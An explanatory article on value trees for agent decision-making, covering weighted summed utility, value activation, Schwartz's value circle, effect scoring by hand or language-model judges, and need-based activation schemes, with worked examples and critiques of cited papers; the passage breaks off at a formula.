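# Choosing actions with a value tree: activating values, weighting them and ranking actions by summed utility

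## What a value tree is and how it produces a choice

A value tree is a hierarchy of the things an agent (a person or a program) cares about. Abstract values such as health, fairness or wealth are at the top, and below them are more concrete values against which the agent can score a possible action. Decision analysts draw these trees to help people with difficult choices, and computer scientists build them into software that has to choose by itself. To choose an action, the agent decides which values matter now, weights them, scores each candidate action, adds up each candidate's weighted scores and ranks them by total. It then applies a final rule that may reject the top-ranked candidate.

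Suppose a woman has a nine o'clock meeting across town and it is raining. She can cycle, catch a bus or call a taxi. Cycling gives her exercise, costs nothing and burns no fuel, but she will arrive soaked. The taxi keeps her dry but is the most expensive and most polluting option. The bus falls in between on most counts. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You* (2017), mention a bike ride like this as a case in which a person's values contradict each other.

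She first decides which values matter this morning. She likes company, and on a free day the chance of meeting a neighbour on the bus would count for something, but today she leaves it out. She keeps exercise, money and the environment, and looking presentable, which she thinks little about on most days, matters a good deal today. She then factors in how much each value means to her in general, with health first. Next she judges how far each way of travelling would help or harm each value and adds up the results. The bus ranks first, the taxi second and the bicycle third. But she has a rule never to risk being late to a client, and this bus runs late one morning in five, so she takes the taxi.

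### The formula and its terms

In this scheme, a *value* is something an agent treats as worth promoting across many situations. It differs from a goal like reaching the office by nine, which the agent can achieve and be done with. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) quotes ten definitions, including one from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that people are guided by the value of fairness rather than trying to reach it. Cranefield and colleagues add that a value is generic (eating well, exercising and avoiding stress all contribute to health) and that it provides a standard for comparing two situations.

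Health is too abstract for anyone to score a taxi ride against it directly. The scoring happens at the bottom of the tree, on the *leaf values*: here exercise, money saved, low emissions, a presentable appearance and company. An *effect score* is a number for how far an action promotes (positive) or harms (negative) one leaf value. The *long-term weight* of a value is its stable importance to this agent, the same from one situation to the next. Its *activation* is how strongly it bears on the present situation, and an activation of zero leaves it out. From these the agent computes the *summed utility* of an action *a*:

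U(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × αᵢ(s) × vᵢ(a)

The index *i* runs over all the leaf values. For leaf value *i*, wᵢ is its long-term weight, αᵢ(s) is its activation in situation *s*, and vᵢ(a) is the effect score of action *a* on it. The product wᵢ × αᵢ(s) is the *effective weight*. Doubling every weight doubles every total but doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so a total is meaningful only when compared with the totals of the other candidate actions.

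With invented numbers, and effect scores from −10 to +10, the wet morning comes out as follows.

| Leaf value | Long-term weight | Activation | Effective weight | Cycle | Bus | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +8 | +2 | 0 |
| Money saved | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Low emissions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | +6 | +2 | −6 |
| Presentable appearance | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −8 | +3 | +8 |
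| Company | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +2 |
| **Summed utility** | | | | **0.2** | **0.9** | **0.4** |

The bus, for instance, has a utility of 0.15 × 2 − 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 0.9. If the meeting is cancelled but it still rains, the activation of a presentable appearance falls from 1 to 0.25. Cycling then rises to 1.4, while the bus drops to 0.45 and the taxi to −0.8. The ranking changes even though the woman's lasting priorities and the effects of the three journeys stay the same.

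All three journeys are *Pareto-optimal* on the four active values, meaning that none has an alternative that is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. She therefore needs weights to choose between them. If the bus had beaten the taxi on every value, she could have ruled out the taxi without deciding how much money a dry coat is worth. Adding utilities allows *compensation*, which means that a large enough gain on one value outweighs any loss on another. On the day without a meeting, for example, cycling ranks first although she still arrives drenched. Adding is valid only under certain conditions. The main one is *preferential independence*, which requires that her trade-offs among some of the values not depend on the levels of the others.

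The formula produces a ranking, and a *selection rule* turns that ranking into a choice. The simplest rule is to take the top-ranked action. The woman's refusal to risk lateness is a different kind of rule, because it can lead her to skip that action.

Writers on the subject use the word "value" for three parts of this calculation. Health is a value, the +8 that cycling earns for exercise is, in much of the literature, the "value" of cycling on that attribute, and the total of 0.9 is the "overall value" of taking the bus. Morgan and Wyner run into this difficulty in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* when they describe functions that return a number for the value of a state with respect to a value. The terms *value*, *effect score* and *summed utility* distinguish the three. The distinction matters because a person can dispute each one separately. Someone may agree that health matters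 but deny that a wet bicycle ride promotes it, or accept both and still object to adding the result to a taxi fare.

### Two lines of descent

Value trees come from decision analysis, a discipline for making hard choices systematically. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst and the client write down a broad objective, split it into narrower ones until each has a measurable attribute, and arrange them all in an objectives hierarchy. They then use multi-attribute value theory to combine the attributes into one figure. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards call the same kind of structure a value tree in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). In this tradition, the tree is built for one decision, such as where to build an airport, and a person reviews the result and may reject it or change the weights. Activation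 is rarely a separate step because the analyst leaves irrelevant objectives out of the tree.

A program that acts all day has no analyst to draw a new value tree for each decision, so it needs a lasting tree and a way to tell which parts apply. Antunes and Coelho proposed an agent architecture called BVG, for beliefs, values and goals, in *Decisions Based upon Multiple Values* (1999). The agent's values are the several dimensions along which it evaluates a situation. They hold that values capture the agent's preferences and cannot be reduced to beliefs, goals or a mixture of the two. The consequences of each action feed back into the decision mechanism, so that the agent can adjust its later choices.

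In *Practical Reasoning Using Values* (2010), Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues objected that earlier systems took for granted which changes in the world promote which values, although people disagree about this. They defined a value as an order of preference and let agents argue about what it means. In a later paper, *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, they break values down step by step until each part depends on a single attribute, an idea they credit to multi-attribute decision theory, citing Keeney and Raiffa. This connects the work on arguing about values with decision theory. Their running example is buying a house. For one buyer, fun means a central neighbourhood close to friends, and for another it means being near nature. Both have fun in their value trees, but they would score the same house in opposite ways.

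Much of the later work builds on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan describe in *BDI Agent Architectures* as the basis of much research on symbolic models of agency. A BDI agent is a program that has beliefs about its surroundings, desires for states it would like to bring about, and intentions, which are the desires it has committed to pursuing. It usually picks a ready-made plan from a library, and when several plans would achieve the same goal, it needs a basis for choosing among them.

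Programmers often give an agent a basis for choosing among plans by listing them in a fixed order. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, instead gave the BDI agent value functions and resolved conflicts over values by argumentation, a formal method for working out which reasons for and against an action hold up against opposing reasons. Cranefield and colleagues represented values as numbers, for a care robot that chooses a meal for its user. They see two advantages in using values rather than separate rules. People's values change little over a lifetime, so they can consistently guide many unrelated decisions, and a user who knows an agent's values can predict what it will do next. The second advantage is more a hope than a finding, because they leave explanation to future work.

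### Schwartz's ten values

Many designers take the top of an agent's value tree from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* describes values as desirable goals that are not tied to any one situation, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and have an order of importance that differs from person to person. It distinguishes ten values by the motive each expresses.

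| Value | Central goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
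| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

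The list forms a circle, with its two ends, universalism and self-direction, next to each other. The closer two values are on the circle, the more similar their motives and the less they conflict. For example, achievement is next to power, so someone who seeks success for herself tends to strengthen her social position too. Benevolence is across from both, so seeking success is likely to get in the way of helping others. Two axes summarize the pattern: self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence, and openness to change opposes conservation.

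Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers added items they thought the questionnaire might lack, and the analysis found no eleventh value, though he grants that nobody can test definitively whether a list of values is complete. The number of values is also partly a matter of choice, and *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the circle into 19. The evidence concerns how people's priorities relate to each other and to their attitudes. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, for example, respondents who valued conformity and tradition were less inclined to agree that gay people should live as they wish, and those who valued universalism and hedonism were more inclined to agree. A designer can infer from the circle which leaves will tend to conflict, but needs another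 source for the effect scores of a particular action.

A single choice need not serve competing values on the circle. According to i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022), a summary of the theory, people pursue such values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A dieter who eats cake on his birthday is not being inconsistent, but a formula that scores one act at a time ignores the salads he ate all week. Cranefield and colleagues deal with this by giving each value a *value state*, a measure of how well it is currently satisfied, which falls when the agent does nothing for it. A neglected value therefore becomes more urgent until a later action serves it.

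Agent designers follow Schwartz's theory to different degrees. Morgan and Wyner found that many papers use only some of his ten values, and so lose some of the conflicts between values that are central to the theory. Osman and d'Inverno draw values from the people concerned instead of using a fixed list, and they report that firefighters in Costa Rica hold categorically different values from those in Catalonia.

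### A family of schemes

The term "value tree" does not refer to a single algorithm. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles on reasoning with values and found that many never define "value". Those that do usually mean an abstract principle that guides behaviour. In their table, 36 works represent values as objects or states, which an action may, for example, promote or demote. Twelve use functions, which typically return a number, and four use plain numbers. A few works fall into more than one group. The general formula needs numbers throughout, so it describes one branch of the field, and the other branches can be compared with it.

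The schemes differ in the shape of the tree, how they handle relevance and how they combine values. Osman and d'Inverno allow a node to have several parents, because equal treatment, for example, is a more specific form of both social justice and equality. Their "tree" is therefore strictly a graph. They give each context its own set of importance numbers and drop a node by setting its importance to zero. Cranefield and colleagues add up weighted shortfalls rather than gains. Their agent compares each value state with a target, squares the shortfall, multiplies it by the value's relevance to the current goal and picks the plan with the smallest total. A shortfall of 40 therefore counts four times as much as one of 20, and a value that has reached its target adds nothing to the total, however far the action would raise it.

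Other authors rank values without using numbers. In van der Weide and colleagues' example of buying a house, the buyer ranks costs above fun and fun above comfort, and an argument from a higher-ranked value defeats one from a lower-ranked value. The buyer doesn't have to decide how many euros an evening with friends is worth. However, the method ignores the size of differences. As van der Weide and colleagues point out, a buyer who ranks costs above centrality would choose a suburban house over a central one even if it were only one dollar cheaper. They suggest including distances between attribute values, which would restore some of the information in a weighted sum.

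In *CAVA*, a scheme from a 2026 workshop, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues order values without weighting them. Their example is a garden sprinkler with two values, keeping the garden watered and conserving water, where the first takes priority. They let a designer leave two values unranked when neither takes precedence, because some values may have no common measure. The general formula doesn't allow this, since every leaf value must have a weight on the same scale.

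## Building the tree and scoring actions at its leaves

Whether a scheme weights its values or only orders them, someone has to connect each abstract value to something an agent can check. In 2013 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a method for engineers who want to build values into a product. His *values hierarchy* has values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018) presents it as a systematic way to make values specific. In one of his examples, chicken husbandry, the value is animal welfare, a norm might be that hens have enough living space, and the matching requirement would be a minimum floor area per hen, which an inspector can measure, unlike welfare itself.

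### From a value to a requirement

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farm-technology project, traces autonomy down through the three layers. A norm is an instruction to designers to do something or refrain from it, such as not steering users' decisions. To meet that norm, the requirements are that the system always reveals the options, gives information about the competing ones and shows the pros and cons of each. Each layer serves the one above it. The system shows an option's drawbacks *for the sake of* not steering the user, and it avoids steering for the sake of autonomy. If a designer cannot say what a requirement is for, either the requirement is unnecessary or the tree is missing a value.

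Each step down the tree requires judgment, not just deduction. Two designers can agree on autonomy and on the norm against steering users, yet disagree about whether a long list of pros and cons helps users decide or tires them. Van de Poel therefore asks whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are enough.

Lecture slides on the method from KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, distinguish *conceptualization*, which clarifies what a value means in general, from *specification*, which makes it precise enough to guide action in one context. Only specification requires knowledge of the field, such as how much room a hen uses, but conceptualization affects everything below it in the tree. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven point out in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (2023) that people often overlook how different conceptualizations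 of one abstract value lead to different design requirements.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe a case from uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. A community of single mothers defined fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to discourage greedy members who ask for help and never offer it. That definition didn't suit a second community, in which volunteers support older people, because the older people usually only ask for help. This community defined fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. Both communities' trees have fairness at the top, but their leaves differ.

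### Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno keep both meanings in one structure, a value taxonomy, which they define as a triple (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, E is a set of links from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I is a function that assigns each node its importance. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties, which are conditions that a program can verify. Property nodes are always leaves. A taxonomy can include a label before anyone has written a property for it. For example, the uHelp taxonomy includes "fair reward", which cannot affect any action's score until someone writes a condition for it.

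A condition is either met or not, whereas ranking actions takes degrees. For the even division of work, Osman and d'Inverno measure the difference Δ between the actual distribution of tasks and a perfectly even one, and they set a tolerance ε. The score is

1 − Δ/ε if Δ is below ε, and −(Δ − ε)/(Δmax − ε) otherwise,

where Δmax is the largest possible difference. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a maximum of 1, a difference of 0.05 scores 0.75, a difference of 0.2 scores 0, and a difference of 0.6 scores −0.5. The choice of tolerance therefore decides where fairness ends and unfairness begins, and an engineer usually makes that choice after the community has finished discussing what fairness means. Properties can also concern an act itself, for instance whether it is a lie, so the leaves need not be limited to outcomes.

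### Building from the bottom up

A designer who works top-down starts with a given set of values. Osman and d'Inverno did this with doctors and firefighters, whose institutions had already defined the relevant values. For uHelp they worked bottom-up, and fairness emerged as a value from meetings with potential users.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, started with no top values. They took 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had the language model GPT-4o name the core value behind each option in one to four words, which produced 2,288 distinct values. They then converted the values into numerical vectors, so that similar meanings lay close together, and grouped neighbours with a standard clustering algorithm. GPT-4o named each cluster, and the researchers repeated the process on the clusters, reducing the 2,288 values to 175, then 33,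 then four. *Perseverance in Love*, for example, falls under *Loyalty in Relationship*, then *Commitment*, then *Benevolence & Connection*.

Chen and colleagues chose the number of levels in the tree and the number of top values themselves, rather than deriving them from the data. A formula then shrinks each level by the same ratio, the cube root of 4/2,288, or about 0.12. Starting from 2,288 values, this would give levels of 276, 33 and 4. The published tree has 175 values instead of 276 at the first of these levels, presumably because the researchers also merged clusters with near-identical names.

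Two of the researchers sorted 458 of the bottom values into the four top categories by hand. They agreed on 423, and the clustering matched their shared answer for 96.7% of those, so the values seem to be in sensible categories. It is less clear whether four categories are enough, because the sorters had to choose one of the four and couldn't propose a fifth. The categories correspond closely to the four regions of Schwartz's circle. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence for the categories, although Schwartz's theory was very probably in the training data of the model that named the clusters.

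This tree isn't ready to be used for choosing actions. Scoring a job offer against 2,288 leaves is impractical, so a designer would have to cut the tree at a higher level, perhaps the one with 33 values. Clustering also puts the most similar values next to each other, but a designer wants neighbouring values that don't overlap. Security and stability, for example, are separate entries among the 33. They differ in meaning, since they are one of the five most common pairs of conflicting values in the women's advice forum, but a safe job would probably score on both. Chen and colleagues also gave each option exactly one value, a simplification they acknowledge. That label explains why someone might take the job, but doesn't show how far the job would promote that value or harm the others.

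### Tests for a good set of leaves

Keeney and Raiffa give five tests for a set of attributes in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and they apply equally to leaf values. The set should be *complete*, covering everything that matters to the decision. For the siting of an airport, an application discussed in Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), a list with cost and travel time but no noise is incomplete. Each leaf should be *operational*, meaning that people can understand it and say how each candidate does on it. "Peace and quiet" is too vague for this, so the analyst could use the number of homes under the flight path instead. The set should be *decomposable*, so that she can consider a few leaves at a time. If noise only matters in homes without double glazing, she has to judge noise and glazing together. The set should also be *non-redundant*, counting no effect twice,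 and *small*, because every extra leaf needs a weight and one score per candidate.

A value tree should be both complete and small. These goals conflict, but an analyst making a single decision can easily compromise. If all the sites are equally safe, the analyst can drop safety without changing the ranking. An agent that reuses its tree for later decisions can't do this, since its future options may differ in safety.

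Redundant leaves are hard to spot because the totals still look reasonable. Suppose the woman with the nine o'clock meeting adds a leaf for dry clothes beside the one for a presentable appearance. In the rain, looking presentable means staying dry, so she gives the new leaf the same effective weight, 0.20, and the same scores of −8, +3 and +8.

| | Cycle | Bus | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed utility before | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
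| Added by "dry clothes" | −1.6 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Summed utility after | −1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The taxi now scores higher than the bus, although she has learned nothing new about either. Halving the weight of each leaf would restore the old totals, but people seldom split weights that exactly.

Two leaves can have similar scores without being redundant. Exercise and low emissions also put the three journeys in the same order that morning, yet she has separate reasons to care about each. A better test is to hold one leaf fixed and ask whether she still cares about the other. If she wouldn't mind getting wet as long as she was certain to look presentable, dry clothes are only a means to looking presentable, and she should delete the dry-clothes leaf.

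Published systems have the same problem. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six values for household decisions: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. It describes the six as largely distinct but also defines happiness as an overarching goal that emerges when people fulfil their various needs. An evening with a close friend could then earn points for intimacy and again for the happiness that intimacy brings.

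### Leaves and actions that serve two values

A value with two parents, such as equal treatment in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, complicates the arithmetic, though it causes no trouble while people are discussing what the values mean. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Tree of Attributes* distinguishes reading a tree as a decomposition of a problem into smaller ones from reading it as an aggregation, in which the program computes each node from those below it. A program that aggregates will use equal treatment twice, once for each parent.

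Suppose each of a leaf's two parents contributes 0.15 to its weight, and an action scores +6 on that leaf. Counting the leaf once at 0.30 gives 1.8, and counting it under each parent at 0.15 also gives 1.8. But if the program uses the full 0.30 on both visits, the leaf adds 3.6. The general formula avoids this double counting by summing over leaves instead of paths.

An action can also serve two values through separate leaves. In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum built value trees for the simulated inhabitants of a fishing village. A villager can become a captain to serve either power or universalism, and can donate money to serve either tradition or universalism. In this model, the action satisfies only the value the villager was pursuing. If she becomes a captain out of universalism, her need for power is unchanged, and she may look for another way to meet it.

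Scores under this rule reflect her motive well but not her situation, because a captain has status whatever her reasons for taking the job. For a summed utility, a designer should score the action on every leaf it affects. Crediting both values isn't double counting here, since status and the state of the sea are different effects.

### The meal example

Cranefield and colleagues give a complete small tree for their care robot. The robot's main value is to support its user. Three abstract values from Schwartz's circle sit below it: the user's self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The next level has four concrete values: the user's decision (which they shorten to "desire"), health, wealth and sustainability. These lead respectively to the goals of a desired, healthy, cheap and sustainable meal.

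The robot can serve toast, a frozen meal, or pizza from either a multinational chain or a local pizzeria. Cranefield and colleagues attach effects to the steps of each plan, so a meal's effects are the sum of those along its path. Choosing pizza adds 20 to desire, buying it locally subtracts 20 from wealth, eating it subtracts 5 from health, and walking to collect it adds 4 to health.

| Meal | Desire | Wealth | Sustainability | Health |
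|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −1 | +20 | −10 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | −7 | +15 | +10 |
| Chain pizza | +20 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Local pizza, on foot | +20 | −20 | +10 | −1 |
| Local pizza, by car | +20 | −20 | +7 | −5 |

Walking is at least as good as driving on all four values, but the robot can only plan on it in good weather. The robot treats good and bad weather as equally likely, so it averages the two rows until it knows which to expect. This gives local pizza −3 for health and +8.5 for sustainability. The ranking of the meals depends on how much each value matters at the time, and no meal is best on all four.

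The tree has some faults by Keeney and Raiffa's tests. It is small, and its leaves are operational if one accepts approximations such as using money to measure wealth, which Cranefield and colleagues note can include other assets. But it is incomplete because it has no leaf for the ease or speed of delivery, which Cranefield and colleagues list among the things the robot must consider. Desire may also overlap with health. If a user wants the frozen meal because it is good for him, its health benefit would raise its score on both leaves.

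### Where the effect scores come from

Cranefield and colleagues set these numbers by hand and give no derivation. The main advantage of hand-set scores is that anyone can read and dispute them, but it is easy to set them inconsistently, as with the zero points in the table. For wealth, zero seems to mean spending nothing. For sustainability, it can't mean having no effect on the environment, because toast scores 20 and making it would hardly improve the environment. This doesn't affect the ranking in a weighted sum, where adding the same amount to every meal's score on one leaf leaves the order unchanged. It can matter in Cranefield and colleagues' own scheme, which squares each value's remaining shortfall.

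The relative size of the scores is harder to defend. The scores in the table imply that walking to the pizzeria undoes four fifths of the harm that eating the pizza does to the user's health. A designer can look for such implications and check them with an expert, in this case a dietitian. She can also have two people score the same actions separately. If their scores differ, they may disagree about the facts rather than the scale. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one person buys an electric car to help the environment, and another takes public transport because he thinks the batteries make electric cars more harmful to it than petrol ones.

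A formula written by hand can even have the wrong sign. For balanced give and take, Osman and d'Inverno want members to offer help at least about as often as they ask for it. But their printed formula gives a higher score the further the ratio of requests to offers rises above 1. If the largest ratio allowed is 10, a member who asks ten times and offers twice scores about +0.44, while one who asks twice and offers ten times scores −0.8. Using the ratio of offers to requests instead fixes the error. Testing the formula on a clearly greedy member and a clearly generous one would have exposed it.

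Hand scoring covers only the actions a designer has foreseen. To score new ones, Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict scores from written descriptions. For the training data, GPT-4 wrote household scenarios with ten possible actions each and scored every action from −1 to +1 on the relevant values. In a separate session, it identified the values again from the text alone, and the researchers discarded scenarios where the answers differed. Four reviewers with backgrounds in AI and psychology then removed implausible actions and inconsistent scores, which left 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions.

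A network trained this way can reproduce GPT-4's mistakes, and a test set labelled by GPT-4 won't reveal them. The test labels here appear to come from GPT-4, and the reported average error of 0.19 is for scenarios, not actions. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either "neutral" or "irrelevant". A designer could detect such problems by having people score a new sample from scratch, ideally including actions from outside the home, and by rewording some actions without changing their effects to see whether the scores change.

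Luo and colleagues' system then mixes each score with a measure of how closely the score's size, ignoring its sign, matches the importance the user gives the value. For a value that the user rates at the maximum, an effect of +1 stays at about +1, but an effect of −1 becomes about −0.4. The system therefore counts serious harm to a person's most important value less than half as much as an equal benefit. Keeping effect scores separate from weights would prevent this imbalance, which can be detected by checking the adjusted scores for effects of −1, 0 and +1.

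The third source is a language model that scores actions directly. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a model estimates how much an agent's behaviour gains on each value. Its estimates correlated strongly with human judgments, though the check used only 20 comparisons, repeated five times.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gives a better idea of how a judge errs. Three psychologists scored 100 records of agents at work, using the same fixed checklists as the judge, with 0, 1 or 2 points per item. They didn't know which model had produced each record or how the judge had scored it. The judge agreed with them on 91.8% of items, and in the most common disagreement it gave a 2 where they gave a 1. This error can affect the ranking because it raises only the scores of actions that partly meet a criterion, so they can tie with actions that fully meet it.

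Using several judges helps reduce random errors. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) averages two models' ratings of how well an action expresses a value and checks how far the ratings differ. But a bias the judges share won't show up as disagreement. When Chen and colleagues gave their Reddit dilemmas to three models from different companies, all three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Those models were making choices, not scoring effects, but judges with the same leaning could agree closely while all underrating how much an action helps a friend.

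Presentation order also matters. About 7.5% of the models' choices changed when Chen and colleagues swapped the two options. A designer can test a judge with the same swap. She can also give it actions that a person has already scored, including some that only partly succeed, because *Agent-ValueBench* found that the judge scored those too generously.

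## Deciding which values bear on the situation

Even an accurate effect score has no influence on the choice if the agent gives that leaf value an activation of zero. On the wet morning, the woman with the nine o'clock meeting knew at once that her appearance mattered and that chatting with a neighbour could wait. A program needs a rule to decide which values matter, and designers have based such rules on how long the agent has neglected a value, signs that something threatens it, and descriptions of the situation.

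People's values may work in a similar way. Shard theory, a hypothesis Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 about how people learn values, holds that human values are contextually activated. Each value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where the person learned it. A man who loves his sister may not think of her all week, then drop everything when she phones from a hospital. However, shard theory doesn't give designers a formula for activating values.

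### Unmet needs

The squared shortfalls that Cranefield and colleagues add up come from a formula for how much a value matters at the moment. For an agent pursuing goal *g*, the current importance of a value *v* is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

The salience sal(v, g) is the value's relevance to the goal. T(v) is the target, which stays the same throughout the agent's life, and S(v) is the value state. Designers can choose the function *f*, but Cranefield and colleagues use f(x) = (max{x, 0})².

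Under this formula, eating pizza today makes pizza less attractive tomorrow. Suppose the care robot's user has a state of 50 for desire and 85 for health. Both targets are 100 and both saliences are 1, while wealth and sustainability have a salience of zero. In the meal table, the chain pizza adds 20 to desire and takes 5 from health, and the frozen meal adds 10 to each. If he eats the pizza and both states fall by 5 overnight, the figures are as follows, with the smaller total of squared shortfalls in bold.

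| | Desire: state | Desire: importance | Health: state | Health: importance | Total after pizza | Total after frozen meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 2,500 | 85 | 225 | **1,300** | 1,625 |
| Tomorrow | 65 | 1,225 | 75 | 625 | 1,125 | **850** |

The robot serves pizza today and the frozen meal tomorrow. Each meal has the same effects on both days, but by tomorrow the user's desire is closer to its target and his health is further from its own target.

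If a value has a shortfall of *x* and an action raises it by *e* without passing the target, the squared shortfall falls by 2xe − e². For small effects, this is roughly the effect score multiplied by twice the shortfall, so the shortfall acts as the activation in the general formula. For larger effects, the e² term reduces the benefit of a gain and increases the penalty for a loss. If desire has a shortfall of 35, raising it by 20 adds 1,000 points and lowering it by 20 subtracts 1,800.

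A value above its target has a current importance of zero. If the robot calculated importance only once, before looking at the meals, it would ignore what each meal costs a rich user. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this by applying the formula to the states each plan would produce. A plan that takes wealth from 110 to 80 therefore has a penalty of 400, even though wealth had no importance beforehand.

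The paper's test case doesn't match its printed formula. It sets all targets to 100, makes the saliences equal, and starts with states of 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The paper reports pizza from the local pizzeria as the best choice. But the lowest total should win, and the formula favors the frozen meal, with 6,554 points against 7,641 for toast, 9,521 for local pizza and 11,150 for chain pizza. Desire starts above its target, so the extra 20 points from pizza bring no benefit. The program may have used a different formula or different numbers from the ones printed, so anyone who reuses the scheme should recalculate the example first.

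The formula has no separate long-term weight. To make health matter more to one user than to another, a designer has to raise its target or its salience for every goal it affects. Cranefield and colleagues also require that two values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle never be important at the same time. This is hard to guarantee when neglected values drain, because an agent that has neglected both its friends and its career will have a large shortfall in each. The requirement would also exclude many of the situations in which people most need help choosing.

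### Draining tanks

In the fishing village that Heidari and colleagues simulated, every villager has a water tank for each value. The level λ, from 0 to 100, shows how well satisfied the value is, and falls by 5 at each time step. The importance τ, on the same scale, is the level below which the value starts to need attention. The priority of refilling a tank is

ρ = (τ − λ)/τ × 100

A value with an importance of 50 and a level of 20 has a priority of 60. One with an importance of 80 and a level of 40 has a priority of only 50, although it is more important and further below its threshold (40 points instead of 30), because the formula measures the shortfall as a share of the importance. Any value whose level falls to 0 has a priority of 100, whatever its importance. If a villager neglects all her values for long enough, their priorities will therefore be equal and no longer reflect which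 values are more important to her.

Importance also determines how quickly a tank fills. An action adds (100 − τ) × σ points, where τ is the value's importance and σ is larger for weightier actions: 2 for organizing a social event, 1 for a month's work in a job, and 0.2 for attending an event or deciding whether to donate to the council. A month's work adds 70 points to a value with an importance of 30, enough to last 14 steps, but only 20 points to a value with an importance of 80, enough for four. The villager therefore has to act on her important values more often. No action adds anything to a value with an importance of 100, so she can never satisfy it.

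Each villager finds the value with the highest priority and keeps only the actions that serve it, instead of adding up scores. If another value's priority is within a small margin δ, she keeps the actions for that value too. She then uses her goals, norms and motives to choose among the remaining actions. When universalism has the highest priority by more than δ, she won't consider becoming mayor, although that job could serve power, tradition or self-direction. The filter doesn't penalize actions for harming her other values, but the designer doesn't have to compare a gain in power with a loss in tradition.

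The selection formula in the 2018 preprint appears to contain a slip. It selects the value with the minimum priority, which would send a villager to the tank that least needs filling. The text specifies the highest priority, so the formula should take the maximum.

Heidari and colleagues ran the village with two sets of importances. Tradition and self-direction had an importance of 50 in both.

| | Power-oriented village | Universalist village |
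|---|---|---|
| Importance of power | 80 | 20 |
| Importance of universalism | 30 | 70 |
| Social life and giving | Always as many commercial events as the rules allow | Villagers serve universalism by donating to the council |
| Fishing | Fewer fishers | Nearly always the maximum number of fishers, and a captain |
| Other work | More people work outside the village than in its factory | Workers move back and forth between the factory and outside jobs |

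Some of these results follow almost directly from the settings. In the value trees, fishing serves universalism and organizing a commercial event serves power, so villagers who need more of a value do more of the actions linked to it. The refill rule also explains the constant events, because with an importance of 80, attending an event adds only 4 points to power, less than the 5 that drain in one step, whereas organizing one adds 40.

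The results for factory work are more informative because the two values behind it, tradition (served by factory jobs) and self-direction (served by outside jobs), both kept an importance of 50. But with fewer fishers there was less fish to process, so the factory had fewer jobs and villagers looked for work elsewhere. One group's values had changed the options available to everyone else. Heidari and colleagues regard a model like this as valid if it reproduces expected relations between variables. The model meets that standard, but they didn't compare its results with a real village, so the test doesn't show that real villagers choose jobs this way.

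### Values at stake

Draining makes sense for values such as stimulation or company, which people miss when they have gone without them. It makes less sense for honesty, because people don't develop a need to tell the truth just by going without occasions to do so. Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013), therefore leave a value dormant until something threatens it. They give each value a set of violation conditions. If the agent comes to believe that one of them holds, the value is "at stake" and the agent adopts a moral goal of re-establishing it. In one of their examples, Max sees a robber attack an old lady. This puts honesty at stake for him, and he stops the robber to restore it.

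An agent that checked only for existing threats to its values would miss those it might create. Battaglino and colleagues therefore have the agent also check what each plan would do. For example, Max wants a chocolate candy that belongs to his friend Mary. Wanting it doesn't threaten honesty, but stealing it would make a violation condition true, so a plan to steal it scores lower because of the self-reproach he would feel.

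Their four equations for the emotions Max anticipates combine into one:

u = P × (goals achieved + values restored − goals thwarted − values threatened) / E

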